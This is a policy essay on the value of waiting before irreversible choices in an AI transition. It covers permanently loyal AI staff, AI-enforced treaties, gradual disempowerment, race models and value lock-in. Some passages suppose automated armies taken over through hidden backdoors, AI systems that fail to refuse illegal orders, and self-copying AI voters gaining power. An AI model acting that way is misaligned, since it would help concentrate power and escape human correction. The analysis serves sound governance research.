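Most calculations of the value of waiting assume that the people who receive new information will be able to act on it. An agency deciding whether to dam a valley, for example, will probably still control the valley in ten years. AI could change who holds power, so the people who discover a mistake might no longer be able to correct it.

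An irreversibility premium applies to such a shift under three conditions:

1. The shift would be hard to undo.
2. People expect to learn something that could change their minds about it before they next have to decide.
3. If they hold back, whoever learns this can still make the choice.

The third condition can fail even when the first two hold. A country that delays building an automated army gains nothing from information that arrives later if a rival with such an army conquers it first.

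AI may also change how long people have to wait for news. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. People would then lose less by waiting for technical news. If the news is ten and a half years away, β is 0.6 and it is better to start the 4-or-0 project today. If the same news arrived in a tenth of the time, β would be about 0.95, waiting would be worth about 1.43, and it would be better to wait.

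But people and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times as fast. Researchers might find out within months whether an AI system follows orders reliably, while voters would still need years to see how a government uses it.

### Permanently loyal AI staff

Dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ruler served by obedient AI systems would no longer need these people. The ruler could store a loyal system and keep replacing the AI workforce with copies of it, so the workforce's loyalty would never have to weaken. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries partly because people can copy the text unchanged, and AI might let a regime copy its whole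 staff unchanged too.

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make the strongest version of this claim. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of values for millions of years or more.

No government has tried this, so the evidence consists of technical arguments and historical analogies. There are several reasons for doubt. The ruler would first have to obtain a loyal system, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that insiders or foreign hackers could take over an automated army, perhaps through a hidden backdoor. A regime that never changed its AI staff would fall behind rivals with newer systems, but every update could alter the staff's loyalties. A world government would have no such rivals, and MacAskill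 and Moorhouse think explosive growth could make such a government more likely.

The case for favoring reversible policies is still strong when a government considers replacing its army with AI, because the change may remove the people who could have reversed it. A government that waits can learn how such systems respond to illegal orders while keeping its human soldiers. In *Radical Optionality*, the legal researchers Winter and Bullock (2026) suggest barring officials from using AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests. That would preserve one of the checks that human soldiers provide, as long as the ruler doesn't control the tests.

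### Binding commitments

Two countries often can't make a treaty because neither trusts the other to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could solve this problem. The countries could build the treaty's limits into their automated armies in a way that each can verify, or give an independent AI system the power to enforce the treaty. Such a treaty could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it.

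Suppose a treaty is worth $1 billion a year to each of two countries for ten years. After that, it is equally likely to bring each country $1 billion a year forever or to cost it $1 billion a year forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent treaty is worth about $7.7 billion to each country, because the later gains and losses cancel out on average. A treaty that lapses after ten years unless both countries renew it is worth about $13.9 billion to each, and the difference of about $6.1 billion is quasi-option value.

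*Better Futures*, an essay collection from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. But an expiry date can weaken a treaty between two countries. If either country expects the other to attack once the treaty lapses, both may spend its last years preparing for war.

It is also unclear how binding these commitments would be. The enforcing system has to run on hardware, and a country that controls that hardware can switch the system off. A system that nobody can switch off also can't be corrected if it contains a mistake.

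### Delegation that is reversible only in name

A government can hand decisions to AI systems while keeping the legal right to take them back. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this right could become worthless. Institutions bypass human judgment because they come to see it as slow and expensive. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what the AI systems recommend. Officials who no longer make decisions lose the skill to question them, and once that skill falls below some level, rebuilding it would cost more than any institution is willing to pay.

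In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures come from equations that already assume a feedback loop between lost skill and further delegation, so they are weak evidence about real governments. A government that foresaw the danger would also have reason to pay for skilled staff before it lost them, much as it pays for an army in peacetime.

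Slow reversal is a disadvantage even if recovery is possible. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, delegation that took a decade of retraining to reverse would have roughly 40 percent of the disadvantage of permanent delegation, not counting any harm done during that decade.

A government that delegates work to an AI system learns how well the system works, but if it relies on the system heavily, it gradually loses the staff who could act on what it learns. An agency can keep learning and retain those staff by delegating in some offices while others continue to do the work themselves. It can test whether delegation is still reversible by switching the system off for a week each year.

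### Whether opposition would prevent lock-in

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. In these accounts, AI slowly takes over work, culture and government, and each loss of human influence leads to the next. Jedlička objects that they include only feedback that makes the problem worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organize against it, so the process could stop, reverse or take a different course in different countries. Jedlička still lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that could shape AI's future.

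This objection works better against some mechanisms than others. People who have delegated too much to AI can still vote, strike and sue, at least for a while. An automated army is dangerous because it could make protest and strikes ineffective, so opposition would have to come before the government built it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill lists several developments that could fix the course of the future, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space, but he is not confident that they will happen. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. On that estimate, most of the uncertainty about how well the future goes would remain in 2100.

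Even the possibility of lock-in gives a government reason for some caution, as Mäler found for development that might be permanent.

### Losing every later choice

The main argument for giving shifts of power a larger premium than other irreversible changes is that they take away more than the single choice lost when a dam is built. People who lose power lose their say in every later choice, including whether to take power back.

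Suppose a decision like the 2-or-0 project comes up every period, and waiting for news adds 0.45 to the value of each. With β = 0.9, waiting adds 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 to the value of the whole series, ten times what it adds to one decision.

The public's loss depends on who takes over. If the new ruler has only a 50 percent chance of making the choice the public would have wanted, the public loses all 4.5. If that chance is 80 percent, whatever the news, the public loses 1.8.

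The argument for favoring reversible policies is sound, but it doesn't always support waiting. If waiting would let someone else take power permanently, the loss of all later choices counts against it. A government will wait too often if it gives great weight to the irreversibility of expanding its own power but none to the irreversibility of losing power to a worse ruler. If it gives that weight only to the risk of losing power, it can justify almost any emergency measure.

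### Entrenchment that people want

Constitutions deliberately make some choices hard to reverse. A bill of rights stops a majority from silencing its opponents, and fixed election dates stop a government from postponing an election it expects to lose. A preference for reversible policies, if applied to every choice, would count against these protections too.

People who distrust a future government can gain by restricting its options, even though a single decision-maker can't gain by giving up an option. In the earlier case, a project's backers capture the next government, which builds the 4-or-0 project whatever the news, so waiting is worth only 0.9. An entrenched rule that let the government build only if the news was good would raise this to 1.35.

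That rule protects people's ability to correct a mistake. Permanently giving one company the Moon's minerals would remove that ability. A premium on reversibility should therefore count more heavily against entrenching policies than against entrenching procedures for changing policy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss political rights for AI systems that might have moral standing. If each copy of a system had one vote, most political power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. A country that later wanted to repeal this rule would have to persuade the new voters to give up their majority.

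A supermajority requirement is a useful compromise. It lets a society correct a rule once a large majority agrees that it was a mistake, but not whenever a narrow majority finds it inconvenient. Sahoo proposes one for agencies that work on long-term risks, so that each new crisis can't drain their budgets.

Some protections have to come early. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI causes explosive progress. Two countries with an even chance of coming out ahead might agree to split the gains, but once they know which of them has won, the winner has little reason to sign. Waiting for more information would prevent the agreement, so the third condition fails.

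### When a rival may act first

At β = 0.9, the 4-or-0 project is worth 1 if started now and 1.35 if the decision waits for the news. If a rival might act first and leave nothing, waiting is better only if the chance of keeping the choice is greater than 1/1.35, or about 74 percent. A β of 0.9 corresponds to a wait of about two years, so waiting is better only if the risk of losing the choice is below roughly 13 percent a year.

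The threshold depends on what the rival's success would mean for the side that waited:

| Result if the rival acts first | Chance of keeping the choice needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| A share of the gains worth 0.5 | 59% |
| Nothing | 74% |
| A loss of 1 | 85% |

All three figures assume that acting now keeps the rival out. If the rival can act anyway, acting now is worth less than 1 and the thresholds fall.

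MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. The leader could buy up scarce minerals and sites for power plants, file patents on a huge scale, or shape international rules in its own favor. A lead could also widen by itself if growth keeps accelerating. In their example, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a period ahead. The leading economy is about 20 times as large as the other at first and about 150 times as large a period later. With steady exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same.

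### Models of AI races

Whether the choice stays open depends partly on what each side expects the other to do. Economists have studied this with option games, in which each player's best time to invest depends on when its rivals will. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a model by the economist Helen Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both rivals to hold back from investing. Tan argues that rivals stop holding back when the first to succeed takes everything and a failure harms everyone.

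In Tan's model, two players decide when to launch AGI. A launch costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the player who launched wins a prize worth V. If it isn't, both players lose D. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

- Launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Each player prefers to launch first once V exceeds I/π, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

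Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is 80 percent. The players then race as soon as the prize is worth 12.5. But a launch has a positive expected value for the player who makes it only if the prize is worth more than 37.5, and for the two players together only if it is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region". If D were 200, the region would extend from 12.5 to 62.5.

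#### When the catastrophe matters

The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares launching with letting the rival launch. If neither launches, there is no catastrophe. With a prize of 25, launching first is worth −10, letting the rival launch is worth −20, and mutual restraint is worth 0. A player should therefore launch only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 percent likely to launch. If D is 200, that threshold rises to 75 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore does discourage racing, unless each player is sure that the other will launch.

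Tan replies that once a race is under way, a rival will accelerate by default. That may be true, but it assumes rival behavior that a verified agreement could change. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report that Tan discusses, finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also treats loss of control as a cost to both sides that can exceed the value of winning safely. It suggests that uncertainty about what superintelligence requires may help, because a confident leader has more reason to race.

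Tan's result for players who distrust each other's safety work is more worrying. Suppose each player thinks its own launch has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. Each then sees launching first as a way to reduce the danger, and the prize needed to justify it falls from 12.5 to zero. In this case, a larger potential catastrophe makes both players more eager to launch.

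Tan proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to make developers post collateral that they would forfeit if they launched without a safety certificate. In the example, a liability of 200 would delay a launch until launching was worthwhile for the two players jointly. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough to cover a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts would still help. The second is to promise the loser a share of the prize, 40 percent in the example. A winner powerful enough to dominate everyone could break that promise, so this remedy needs a binding commitment, which AI may or may not make possible.

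Tan doesn't calculate the value of waiting and leaves that for future research. In Tan's model, as in Bostrom's timing model, safety improves on a known schedule, so nobody learns anything that could change their plan.

#### Whether rivals can stop together

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that respond to each other. Each firm's technology improves until the firm permanently stops developing it. The more advanced the leading technology, the greater the risk that further development will cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

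Suppose that each year of development raises a firm's own profits by 5 percent and lowers its rival's by 3 percent. The yearly risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of development. If the firms had to stop on the same date, they would choose to stop after two years, when the risk equals each firm's net gain of 2 percent (5 minus 3). If each firm chose its own date, at least one would continue for five years, until the risk equals its private gain of 5 percent. The total chance of disaster would then be about 12 percent, compared with about 2 percent if both stopped after two years.

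This assumes that each firm sees at once when the other stops. If firms find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Disaster is also certain if each firm is too unsure that its rival is rational enough to stop. Faster monitoring usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model stopping as reversible, so a firm can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that their technology never gets ahead of safety.

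Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 10 percent a year, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. Pacing development to match safety then gives up 5 percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5 percent a year. But they might still race. Of the two strategies, only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable in a middle range, and only pacing is stable when the risk is high.

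In this model, unlike in Tan's, the race ends if the danger is great enough. A firm that pauses can influence what its rival does next, and it can catch up if the rival goes ahead. But pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a cheater can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

None of these three models includes quasi-option value, because the firms in them already know how risk depends on technology. The models are useful for judging whether a government or firm that waits will still have a choice. According to Fudenberg and Koh, a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues does let players in a race learn by waiting.

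#### Delays and standards

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that trying to slow a race by requiring a delay before each release would backfire. In Qi's model, two firms improve their AI systems over time, and the first to release one gets most of the market. Firms have to freeze a system when they submit it for review. Qi concludes that they would respond to the delay by submitting earlier, so the public would get a worse system on the same date as before.

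That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the model. A fixed delay reduces the payoffs to the first and second firms in the same proportion, so it shouldn't change when they submit, and they would release the same system later. The delay would still be wasteful, because nobody in the model uses it to learn anything. Qi's preferred policy, a minimum safety standard, gives firms a reason to keep improving a system until it passes. A mandatory delay makes more sense if independent researchers study the system in the meantime and the regulator can still block its release.

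Companies may also treat their own releases as options. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a firm that chooses between small patches, which are easy to reverse, and larger changes, which aren't. It predicts that the firm will publish less technical information just before a larger change.

### The dispute over AI regulation

Both opponents and supporters of preparing to regulate AI appeal to the value of waiting. In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold a real option, meaning they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. New AI legislation, especially rushed state laws, may address the wrong problems. Rinehart adds that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned, since the federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer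 protection and anti-discrimination law.

Winter and Bullock agree that governments should avoid rigid rules for now. They point to a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law.

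Winter and Bullock argue that a government has to prepare early to keep its option open, because hiring experts, setting up secure ways to share information and writing flexible legal powers take years. Governments that begin only when the danger is obvious may be too late. Winter and Bullock want them to start now with reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, model testing and better security against the theft of AI systems.

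Winter and Bullock also think inaction by one level of government could be irreversible. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. They note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to repeal the ban or pass its own rules soon. They worry that a law against regulating would be as hard to repeal as the laws that concern Rinehart.

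Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment that policymakers can delay, expand, revise or abandon. But they think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm from AI could be close to existential.

| | Rinehart | Winter and Bullock | Gibson and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main things treated as hard to undo | Premature laws | Rigid laws, bans on state laws, years lost before building expertise | Near-existential harm |
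| What time will reveal | Where problems arise | What AI can do and how to govern it | How well the rules work |
| Who can act on it | Existing agencies and courts | Agencies with more staff, information and flexible powers | Policymakers willing to reopen decisions |

The disagreement is largely about the third condition. Suppose regulating AI is like the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9. Regulating now is worth 1, and waiting is worth 1.35 if the government can still act later. If an unprepared government has only a 50 percent chance of acting in time, waiting is worth 0.675, so the government should regulate now. If preparation raises the chance to 90 percent, waiting is worth 1.215, so the government should prepare and wait, as long as preparing costs less than 0.215.

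Rinehart's argument depends on agencies that can respond when problems appear, so someone who opposes early regulation has a good reason to support building the government's capacity. Rinehart also holds that detecting existential risks matters more than preventing them, but detection is useful only while someone can still prevent the harm.

Winter and Bullock go too far when they argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. A $10 billion program with that chance of success has to bring more than $200 billion in benefits if it works. Benefits that large are possible from a technology as important as the Industrial Revolution, but supporters of each program still have to show how it would contribute.

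A stronger government can also misuse its power. Winter and Bullock accept this and deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list. Most of their proposals would expand what a government knows rather than what it can command. Even so, a later administration will control whatever this one builds. A reader of Bullock (2026), which makes the same argument more briefly, points to a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and thinks the decision will make it harder to build an expert staff.

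Another reader observes that a government that can act still has to decide when to do so. Winter and Bullock suggest writing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as an AI system passing a test of dangerous abilities. If a rule is meant to guard against a shift of power, the event has to occur while the people relying on the rule can still enforce it.

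## Irreversible changes in culture and values

If a policy changes what people want, the public can lose the ability to recognize a mistake even while keeping its power. The standard model leaves out this possibility because it uses the same measure of welfare for both periods. Only the decision-maker's knowledge of θ changes between them. If people come to value the valley more, the model represents this as new information about the valley.

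In practice, people change their minds about a policy for several reasons:

- They may learn facts, for example that the valley shelters a fish that lives nowhere else.
- They may learn what they already had reason to value. People who object to cruelty might realize that they never had a good reason for making an exception for fish.
- The policy itself may change their values. People who grow up beside a reservoir may love boating, feel no loss at never having seen the river, and be glad that somebody built the dam.

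The irreversibility premium applies unchanged when people learn facts. It also applies when they come to understand their own values better, because an analyst can treat the right weight to give the valley as another unknown in θ. In the valley example, the $160 million and $40 million could correspond to two answers to an ethical question rather than a biological one.

But ethical debate is less reliable than a wildlife survey, which lowers QOV. If ten years of debate had an 80 percent chance of reaching the right answer, QOV would fall from $30 million to $18 million. Waiting would then be worth $118 million, still more than the $110 million from building now. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the debate has more than a two-thirds chance of reaching the right answer.

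### Approval that a policy creates

Suppose a government is considering giving every young child an AI companion. Most parents would object if they knew the children would form few close friendships. But if the program goes ahead, the children will grow up attached to their companions, and thirty years later a large majority of adults will approve of it.

That majority is evidence in favor of the program only if a bad program would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose that, by standards today's parents accept, the program is equally likely to be good or bad for children. If most people would eventually approve either way, their approval doesn't change the odds. If majority approval has a 90 percent chance after a good program and a 60 percent chance after a bad one, approval raises the probability that the program was good only from 50 to 60 percent. Disapproval would be much stronger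 evidence, because people would have turned against something they grew up with. It would lower the probability to 20 percent.

The government would therefore learn less than it might expect from a trial with a small group of children. Suppose the program has the payoffs of the 2-or-0 project, with β = 0.9, and the government can judge it only by asking the trial's graduates. Their answers are worth 0.135, compared with 0.45 for fully reliable answers. If they would approve of the program regardless of its payoff, their answers are worth nothing. The government would do better to look at evidence that doesn't depend on the graduates' tastes, such as their health or ability to hold a job.

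A policy can change people's values without being suspect. Schools teach children to read, and nearly all literate adults are glad they learned. Reading also exposes them to arguments against their schooling, so their approval has survived some criticism. Approval is weaker evidence for a policy that leaves people unable or unwilling to consider the alternatives.

Today's parents aren't neutral judges either, since they value friendship partly because they grew up with friends. This is a reason to introduce companions in some communities and not others, so that neither way of life disappears before people can compare them.

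Approval can also mislead when nobody's values have changed. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out that false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

### Uncertain future preferences

Economists have studied a simpler case, in which preferences change for reasons that have nothing to do with the policy. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, model a society that uses up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, people's tastes change once and for all. The satisfaction they get from any amount of consumption is then multiplied by 1 + a with probability q, or by 1 − b with probability 1 − q. The expected multiplier is

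Γ = q(1 + a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)

If Γ is 1, society should use the oil exactly as it would if tastes would never change. If the date of the change is known, society should consume less at first when Γ is above 1 and more at first when it is below 1. Beltratti and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about future preferences is not a reason to conserve unless people today believe that later generations will, on average, care more about the resource.

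This version of the model doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Multiplying all future satisfaction by the same number doesn't change the best way to use the remaining oil, so learning the new tastes would never change anyone's plans. That makes QOV zero, whatever the source of the information.

In their second version, people also value the stock for itself, as they might value a standing forest. Learning about future tastes then matters, because a later generation can cut more of the forest if it cares less about it but can't bring it back if it cares more. Beltratti and colleagues show that society may conserve either more or less than it would if tastes were fixed. It conserves less if the chance that people will come to care more is small enough.

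A simplified example isolates the effect of uncertainty. Suppose each unit of forest is worth 1 when cut, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the last of S standing units provides 5/S a year. With fixed tastes, society should keep 100 units. Now suppose tastes have a 5 percent chance of changing each year, and the change is equally likely to raise or lower the value of standing forest by half. Society would want 150 units after a rise and 50 after a fall. Until it knows which will happen, it should keep about 117, even though the expected value of standing forest hasn't changed. The conditions that Beltratti and colleagues derive also imply more conservation whenever the yearly chance of a change in tastes is constant and that expected value stays the same.

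This work supports extra caution about a forest that people value for itself, but only if its assumptions hold. It assumes that the planner accepts whatever later generations prefer and can compare how strongly different generations feel, and that tastes change independently of how much forest is left. If a policy itself shapes tastes, the same rule could justify flooding the valley as long as children were taught not to miss it.

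### Leaving the choice to wiser successors

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, sometimes argue that humanity should keep its options open so that wiser successors can decide what to do. The argument has five premises:

1. People today don't know what kind of long-term future would be best, or whether it would be good at all.
2. Later generations will understand this better.
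3. They will be free to act on what they know.
4. They will want to act on it.
5. Extinction or lock-in would take the choice away permanently.

If all five are true, people today should try to prevent extinction and lock-in even if they are unsure whether the future will be good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) raises the related concern that AI could irreversibly lock in today's values and so prevent moral progress.

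*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* makes the usual objection that successors are least likely to be free and well-meaning in the futures that most need correcting.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how often successors would correct a bad future. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −120, on a scale where extinction counts as 0. Its average value is −10. If successors always recognized a bad future and changed course, raising its value to 0, the average would be 50. The average would be positive if they did this in more than about 17 percent of bad futures.

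Whether they would depends mostly on why the future is bad. If people are harming animals or digital minds because they don't know that those beings can suffer, new knowledge may be enough to change their behavior. It won't be enough if they know and don't care, or if a few rulers prevent everyone else from acting. The option-value argument is therefore reasonable when the harm comes from honest mistakes, but weak when it comes from cruelty or tyranny. Someone who relies on the argument should also support free debate and limits on concentrated power, since these help make its third and fourth premises true.

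The second premise also depends on successors having enough time to learn. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares rapid technological progress to a version of the last century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If irreversible decisions come every few months, successors may have to make them before becoming any wiser.

### Cultural drift

A more basic objection to preserving options is that culture will change irreversibly whatever a government does, so no choice can preserve present values. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), Hanson argues that cultures stay healthy only if there are many of them and the ones that go wrong die out. Three hundred years ago, there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease quickly eliminated those that functioned badly. Now most of the world's elites share one culture, which changes quickly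 and faces little selection pressure except from differences in birth rates.

Hanson expects shared norms to drift in harmful directions as a result, even while businesses and technology keep improving. He thinks the evidence is clearest for fertility. He predicts that if current trends continue, the world's population will shrink and small religious groups such as the Amish, whose population has been doubling every twenty years, will dominate within a few centuries.

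That forecast is very sensitive to its assumptions. Over three centuries, a group grows about 33,000-fold if it doubles every twenty years, but only about 1,000-fold if it doubles every thirty. Hanson also judges a culture by whether it survives, which is different from whether its values are good. A reader of *Culture As A Cruel Master* (2024) asks why anyone should defend today's values against drift when earlier drift produced them.

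Even if Hanson is right, drift doesn't make every option equally irreversible. The value of waiting depends on whether later officials will still use what they learn for purposes that people today would accept. Suppose they might want the opposite, and build after bad news but not after good. For the 4-or-0 project at β = 0.9, waiting is better as long as the chance of that is below about 19 percent. Values rarely change that much in the two years that a β of 0.9 represents. They may over several generations, so drift is a better argument against very long delays than against waiting for the next scientific report.

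Some drift may also be predictable. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson suggests that as people grow richer and safer, they return to the egalitarian values of hunter-gatherers. He asked three language models to list Western cultural changes in four periods and classify them. Among the changes they could classify, 89 percent of those in the last century were toward forager values, compared with 37 percent of those between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the models both chose and classified the changes. If a change in values is foreseeable, an analyst should include it in a project's expected benefits, as Fisher and colleagues did for wilderness at Hells Canyon, and count only the unpredictable part toward QOV.

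Hanson's preferred remedy is to steer culture deliberately. In *the end of culture*, he says this would require learning how to manage cultures, building more capable governments and persuading people to care more about whether their culture survives. He proposes practicing on companies, whose cultures are easier to study. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* reports that about two-thirds of corporate efforts to change culture fail, even though chief executives have great power and strong incentives.

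A program to change a whole society's values would face the same problem as the AI companions. If it succeeded, people would approve of it partly because it had changed them. Its supporters should therefore say in advance what evidence would show that it had failed.

### AI and the diversity of beliefs

If AI makes people's beliefs more alike, it could also make mistakes harder to notice. Suppose ten communities live in different ways and each has an independent 5 percent chance of discovering a serious flaw in a policy. The chance that at least one discovers it is about 40 percent. If all ten think alike, that chance may be only 5 percent. For the 2-or-0 project at β = 0.9, QOV would fall from 0.18 to about 0.02. A loss of diversity can therefore reduce the value of waiting on many other decisions.

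*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how language models might entrench false beliefs. People learn from the models, and developers train new models on what people write. If people trust the models too much, this loop can make a whole population confident of something false. The paper reproduces the effect in simulations. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, conceptual diversity fell around the release of new model versions, which the paper treats as partial support. This doesn't show that the loss of diversity is permanent or that the shared beliefs are false.

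*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews the research and finds more evidence that language models reduce diversity than that they increase it. But AI could also divide people. A reader of *the end of culture* expects AI to give everyone a personalized media world, continuing the fragmentation that began with cable television.

Experiments show that short conversations with AI can change opinions, though not always in the same direction. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people talked with one of six language models for about ten minutes. On a scale from 0 to 10, their views moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. The shifts resembled those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions, but partisan polarization fell only in the polls.

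Whether such changes count as learning depends on what caused them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59 percent of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 percent of those who talked to a balanced one. The study had only 83 participants, but it suggests that people's opinions can depend on a chatbot's design as well as on the facts.

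*Just the Facts* (2026), which examines why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, uses a better test for separating learning from other kinds of influence. Some participants are told beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds, and others are told that the conversation is a debate. If the AI still reduces belief after these warnings, the effect probably doesn't depend on people mistaking it for a neutral source. People who give up a false belief because of good evidence become more alike, but they don't lose anything worth preserving.

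### What a decision market could settle on

A futarchy needs a definition of welfare to settle its bets, and a policy such as the AI companions would change the voters who write that definition. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson explains that traders' contracts would use the measure in force when they bet. Later voters could change the measure only for new bets. If today's definition includes friendship, losing it would lower the welfare measure used to settle today's bets, even if nobody minded the loss thirty years later.

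This protection depends on what today's definition measures. One option on Hanson's list, proposed by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, is to ask citizens each year how well their lives have gone. A policy could raise that measure by making people easier to please.

Hanson suggests including long-term effects by giving some weight to welfare as officials will define it in twenty years, but this has the same weakness. Suppose the companions would lower welfare by 3 points as defined today but raise it by 10 points as defined by voters who grew up with them. If the later definition had more than about 23 percent of the weight, the market would approve the program and Hanson's veto market would not stop it.

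Using only today's definition avoids this problem but ignores any moral progress in the meantime. A third possibility, original to this report, is to leave one region out of the program and settle all the bets by the definition its voters choose in twenty years. Those voters would have had the same time to learn, but the companions wouldn't have raised them.

| Definition used to settle the bets | Includes later moral learning | Excludes approval created by the policy |
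|---|---|---|
| Today's | No | Yes |
| The adopting regions' in twenty years | Yes | No |
| A non-adopting region's in twenty years | Yes, except what only experience of the policy could teach | Yes |

The region would have to be similar to the rest of the country and fairly isolated from it. That might be possible for a school program, but not for an AI system that everyone uses. The region's voters might also be biased against a way of life they had never tried.

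A government facing the wider problem of cultural drift has to choose between a fixed measure and one that can change. In *Culture As A Cruel Master*, Hanson argues that a world government permanently tied to a simple measure such as population or GDP would probably resist drift but get many trade-offs wrong. One that updated a detailed measure every few years would be closer to what people want, but would drift along with them. He later suggested giving some weight to a fixed, distant goal. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, he concedes that this isn't enough, because people denounce market prices that conflict with their shared morals, and a government needs public support to act on those prices.

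Hanson would not let markets approve proposals that substantially change how welfare is measured. For a treaty that does so, he suggests that markets approve one part and voters the other. A government could treat the companions the same way. Traders would estimate the effects on children's health, skills and friendships, and how much the program would change voters' later definition of welfare. Voters would then decide whether they wanted that change.

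Schools, immigration and broadcasting all change voters' values a little, so the government would need a threshold for requiring a separate vote. It could base the threshold on the traders' estimate of how much the definition would change, and lower it for policies that are hard to reverse.
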